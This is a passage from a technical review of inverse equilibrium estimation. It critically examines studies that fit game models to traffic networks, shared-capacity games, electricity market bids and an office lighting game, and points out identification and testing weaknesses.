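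The estimator requires the traffic on each link and the demand for each trip, but the data included neither. The researchers inferred traffic from speed using Greenshields' model, in which speed falls linearly as the number of cars per mile rises. They then estimated demand from the inferred traffic, at first assuming no congestion. On the larger networks, they adjusted demand to bring the model's equilibrium closer to the inferred traffic, so a close match there is partly a result of that adjustment.

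Greenshields' model implies that when a trip takes r times as long as on an empty road, traffic is 4(1/r)(1 − 1/r) times capacity. A trip on a road at capacity therefore takes twice as long as on an empty one, whereas the standard engineering formula makes it only 15% longer. As r rises above 2, the inferred traffic falls, so a jammed road and a quiet one can have the same inferred traffic.

The speeds also give the actual travel time on every segment, so Zhang and colleagues could have compared the estimated cost with a measured one, which few field studies allow. They do not report this comparison. They tuned the estimator by cross-validation but give no prediction error for days left out of the fit.

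They fitted a separate curve for each of 20 combinations of month and time of day. The curves for the morning and evening peaks rose more steeply than the others. They attribute this to heavier congestion at those hours, but g is supposed to describe the roads, which don't change with the hour. A wrong functional form or wrong demand estimates would also make the fitted curve vary by hour, just as a pseudo-true parameter depends on which contexts the analyst samples.

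With the fitted model, they computed the price of anarchy, which is the drivers' total travel time divided by the lowest total a planner could achieve by choosing everyone's route. For evening traffic in April 2012, it averaged about 1.5 on all three networks. They describe this as a potential efficiency gain of about 50%, although total travel time would fall by only a third. On the middle-sized network, the daily values ranged from close to 1 to more than 2.2 and had no obvious correlation with those for the largest network, which contains the middle-sized one.

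The average of 1.5 is also sensitive to errors in demand, because the numerator uses the inferred traffic and the denominator uses the estimated demand. In the earlier example of 10,000 cars and two roads, drivers spend 160,000 minutes in equilibrium. A planner could reduce the total to 151,000 by sending 3,000 cars down the first road, so the price of anarchy is 1.06. If the analyst has the right traffic but underestimates demand by 10%, at 9,000 cars, the planner's total becomes 135,000 minutes and the ratio rises to 1.19, which roughly triples the apparent waste from 6% to 19%.

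A test on a standard model of Anaheim, California, where the true demand is known, suggests that such errors are hard to remove. Zhang and colleagues gave their adjustment procedure the true curve and a set of demands that were each up to 20% off. After seven rounds, the squared error in traffic had fallen by more than half, but the demands were barely closer to their true values. Recovering the curve went better, with polynomials of degree 4, 5 and 6 coming very close to the true quartic and only the cubic visibly off.

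They also ranked the interstate links by how much a small improvement to each would lower the potential function that the equilibrium minimizes. This function can fall while total travel time rises, as happens when the new road is added in Braess's paradox.

*Joint Estimation of OD Demands and Cost Functions in Transportation Networks* (Wollenstein-Betech, Sun and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, estimates demand and travel times together instead of one after the other. The method is demonstrated on the small Braess network.

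### Drivers who share limited road space

In the Massachusetts model, traffic can exceed a road's capacity, but this causes delay. Allen and colleagues treat capacity as a hard limit on the combined traffic of all players, which makes the game a generalized Nash game. Each shared limit adds a multiplier to the estimation problem, and the same multiplier appears in every player's optimality condition.

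The cement firms that share a railway show what this does. The railway carries 4 units, the analyst knows that s = 10 and b = 1, and the observed outputs are (3.5, 0.5). At this profile F = (c₁ − 2.5, c₂ − 5.5). With a common multiplier λ, both F₁ + λ and F₂ + λ must be zero, so

λ = 2.5 − c₁ = 5.5 − c₂

The analyst learns that firm 2's cost is exactly 3 higher than firm 1's, but not how high either cost is. If each firm had its own multiplier, the data would imply only that c₁ is at most 2.5 and c₂ at most 5.5. The exact difference therefore depends on assuming a common multiplier, and it is wrong if the railway allots space by some other rule. If the firms had settled on (2, 2), which is also a generalized Nash equilibrium at the true costs of 1 and 4, the same calculation would have implied that their costs were equal.

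Allen and colleagues test their method on simulated data. In one example, ten players travel on a grid of 16 junctions and 48 one-way roads. The cost of using a road is a base cost plus a congestion coefficient times the road's total traffic. The true base costs and coefficients are random numbers between 2 and 10. The data are the equilibrium flows for all 240 pairs of start and destination. The estimator minimizes violations of the optimality conditions, with one shared multiplier for each combination of road and pair, or 11,520 in all.

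The fitted game almost perfectly reproduced the flows in the 240 cases used to fit it, with a total error of about 0.000008. The root-mean-square error per road was about 0.36 for the congestion coefficients and about 3.2 for the base costs. Guessing a base cost of 6 for every road would have given an error of only about 2.3.

At least part of this error arises because route choices don't uniquely determine the roads' base costs. Suppose we add 1 to the base cost of every road into a junction and subtract 1 from every road out of it. Routes through the junction cost the same as before, routes that end there all cost 1 more, and routes that start there all cost 1 less, so no driver has a reason to switch. Allen and colleagues call their parameters a reasonable solution because the flows match, and they are reasonable for predicting traffic on the same grid. But if the city built a new road,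 drivers would compare its cost with the true costs of the old routes, and the fitted model could be badly wrong about how many would switch.

More recent methods, including those of Feik et al. and Cui et al., have also relied on simulated tests. Aguirre Salazar et al. used SUMO, a traffic simulator, to study which of two drivers yields at a junction without signals. SUMO's vehicles follow programmed driving rules, so they have no true utilities to recover. The test can show only whether the fitted utilities reproduce how often the vehicles yield.

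### Electricity suppliers

In a day-ahead electricity market, each supplier submits a curve that gives the price it wants at each level of output. The market operator then finds the price at which supply meets demand. Chen, Paschalidis and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Past Bids to Participate Strategically in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets*, use the VI method to estimate rival suppliers' costs from past bids. Supplier i bids α_i + β_iP_i for output P_i, and its utility is its profit. Its marginal cost is

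θ_i1 + θ_i2ξ + β_iP_i

where ξ is the fuel price. Chen and colleagues assume that everyone knows the slope β_i and that suppliers bid strategically only through α_i, so the unknowns are θ_i1 and θ_i2.

The data are simulated, so the true costs are known. Each market has between 2 and 10 suppliers and 200 past observations. The estimator minimizes the largest slack. It fits to a random half of the observations and checks the predicted bids against the other half, then repeats this with new random halves, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the best result. Another 100 observations serve as a test set.

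With exact equilibrium bids, the method recovered the costs exactly. When the bids were up to 1% off, the average error in the cost parameters was between 0.9% and 3.4%, depending on the number of suppliers. With five suppliers and bids up to 10% off, the average error was about 10%. Noise flattened the utilities of the cement firms in the section on noise, but it did not do so here because the unknown parameters do not multiply the noisy bids.

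For the same reason, setting the costs to zero would not explain the bids, so the estimator did not need a normalization. Chen and colleagues imposed one anyway, requiring each supplier's marginal profit to be exactly zero in the median observation of the training half. This forces the fit through a single noisy data point, which probably explains some of the variation between random halves.

They also compared their predictions with those of an older method that relies on the average of rivals' past bids. The table shows the average error with five suppliers and 1% noise, when a typical bid was about 20. Past demand ranged from 50 to 100 and the fuel price from 10 to 30, so the first and last rows lie outside the range of the data.

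| Demand | Fuel price | Error of the fitted game | Error of the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 8 | 0.06 | 1.58 |
| 75 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 110 | 35 | 0.14 | 2.06 |

The fitted game extrapolates well, but the older method is a weak baseline because it does not account for how bids respond to demand and fuel prices. In this simulated market, equilibrium bids are linear in both, as long as every supplier is active and bids below the cap. An ordinary regression of past bids on demand and fuel price should therefore also extrapolate well, without fitting a game. The estimated costs would be more useful for predicting what happens when a supplier enters or closes, but the experiments do not test this.

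The simulated suppliers also played exactly the game that the estimator assumes. In a real market, it may be hard to tell which game the suppliers are playing. In *Cournot versus Supply Functions*, Willems, Rumiantseva and Weigt compared two models of the German electricity market, one in which firms choose quantities and one in which they choose supply curves. They fitted each model by adjusting the share of output that firms had already sold under contract. A firm gains from a higher price only on the output it has not yet sold, so a larger contracted share makes it behave more competitively. After this adjustment, both models explained the same share of the variation in prices.

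Willems and colleagues recommend the quantity model for short-term analysis because it can handle more market detail, not because it fits better. *Inverse Equilibrium Analysis of Oligopolistic Electricity Markets* proposes an inverse method for testing whether a market structure fits observed outcomes. The German result suggests that such a test may not distinguish between candidate market structures when each has a parameter that can be adjusted to offset the differences between them.

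### Lighting in a shared office

In 2014, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the lighting of a shared office into a game. Its 20 occupants could vote for any brightness from 0 to 100% of the maximum, and the system set the lights to the average vote. Lower votes earned more points, which improved the odds of winning a gift card. Konstantakopoulos, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Social Game for Building Energy Efficiency*, report the first three months. They write occupant i's utility as

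−(x̄ − x_i)² + θ_i · ln(i's share of the points)

where x_i is the vote and x̄ is the average vote. The first term stands for comfort and θ_i is the weight on winning.

This utility has no parameter for how bright an occupant likes the room. If θ_i is zero, the best vote is the average of everyone else's. Occupant 2 often voted for 60 or 70%, and the model can account for this only through the weight on winning. A follow-up, *A Robust Utility Learning Framework via Inverse Optimization* (Konstantakopoulos, Ratliff and colleagues, 2017), replaces the logarithm with a term proportional to −x_i² and estimates occupant 2's weight at −0.7. Occupant 2 probably just wanted more light, although the negative weight literally means that they disliked winning.

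The 2014 estimator makes each occupant's marginal utility as close to zero as possible. The paper justifies this by saying that all the observed votes lay strictly between the limits, yet it reports that occupant 14 often voted for 0%. A vote of zero gives only a lower bound on θ_i, because anyone with a stronger desire to win would cast the same vote. The bound depends on the other votes. With 20 participants, the formula gives a bound of about 3,700 when the average vote is 20% and about 5,500 when it is 30%.

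This probably explains why the estimates changed when the researchers changed the default brightness, which applied to anyone who did not vote. The table shows estimates of θ_i for two occupants during daylight hours.

| Default brightness | Occupant 8 | Occupant 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,847 | 3,219 |
| 20% | 3,386 | 3,350 |
| 60% | 5,741 | 6,180 |

A higher default raises the average, and with it the lower bound. It need not have made anyone keener to win.

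The fitted game predicted the next day's votes with a mean squared error of 12.46, compared with 13.42 for assuming that everyone would repeat their previous vote. This is a modest improvement, and the 2014 paper describes no separate test data.

The 2017 paper improves on this by including multipliers for the limits of 0 and 100% in its estimator and by setting aside a fifth of the data for testing. The experiment lasted 285 days and collected 6,885 votes, but the reported results come from 42 days with a default of 20%, when occupants cast 220 votes. The test set therefore has only about 44 votes.

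| Estimator | Test error, original utilities | Test error, mixed utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained least squares | 22.53 | 8.44 |
| Bagging | 8.31 | 6.38 |

The errors are root mean squares in percentage points of brightness. Bagging averages the estimates from many resampled datasets, and here it also allows for errors that are correlated or vary in size. For some occupants, the "mixed" utility combines their own estimated utility with those of others whose estimates are correlated with theirs.

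The best of these forecasts, bagging with mixed utilities, still did worse than simply repeating the previous value. The paper reports a scaled error of 1.84 for it, meaning that its average error was 1.84 times the average error of that simple rule on the training data. The simple rule could not predict how people would respond to a different lottery, which is what the researchers ultimately want to know, but the paper does not test the fitted game on that question either.

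Konstantakopoulos and colleagues note that they observe only the votes, not the utilities. For occupant 8, who usually voted zero, least squares gave a utility that peaked above zero, while bagging gave one that peaked at zero. They reasonably prefer the second because it matches the votes. But it is hard to estimate from the votes how much occupant 8 cared about winning, because any large enough weight on winning leads to a vote of zero. The estimated weight before bagging was 298, with a standard error of about 250.

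Mixing the utilities improved most forecasts of individual votes but made the estimates harder to interpret. Occupant 14's mixed utility draws on the estimates for occupant 8, who nearly always voted for darkness, and occupant 2, who preferred a bright room. The mixed utility may help predict occupant 14's votes, but it no longer describes that occupant's own preferences.
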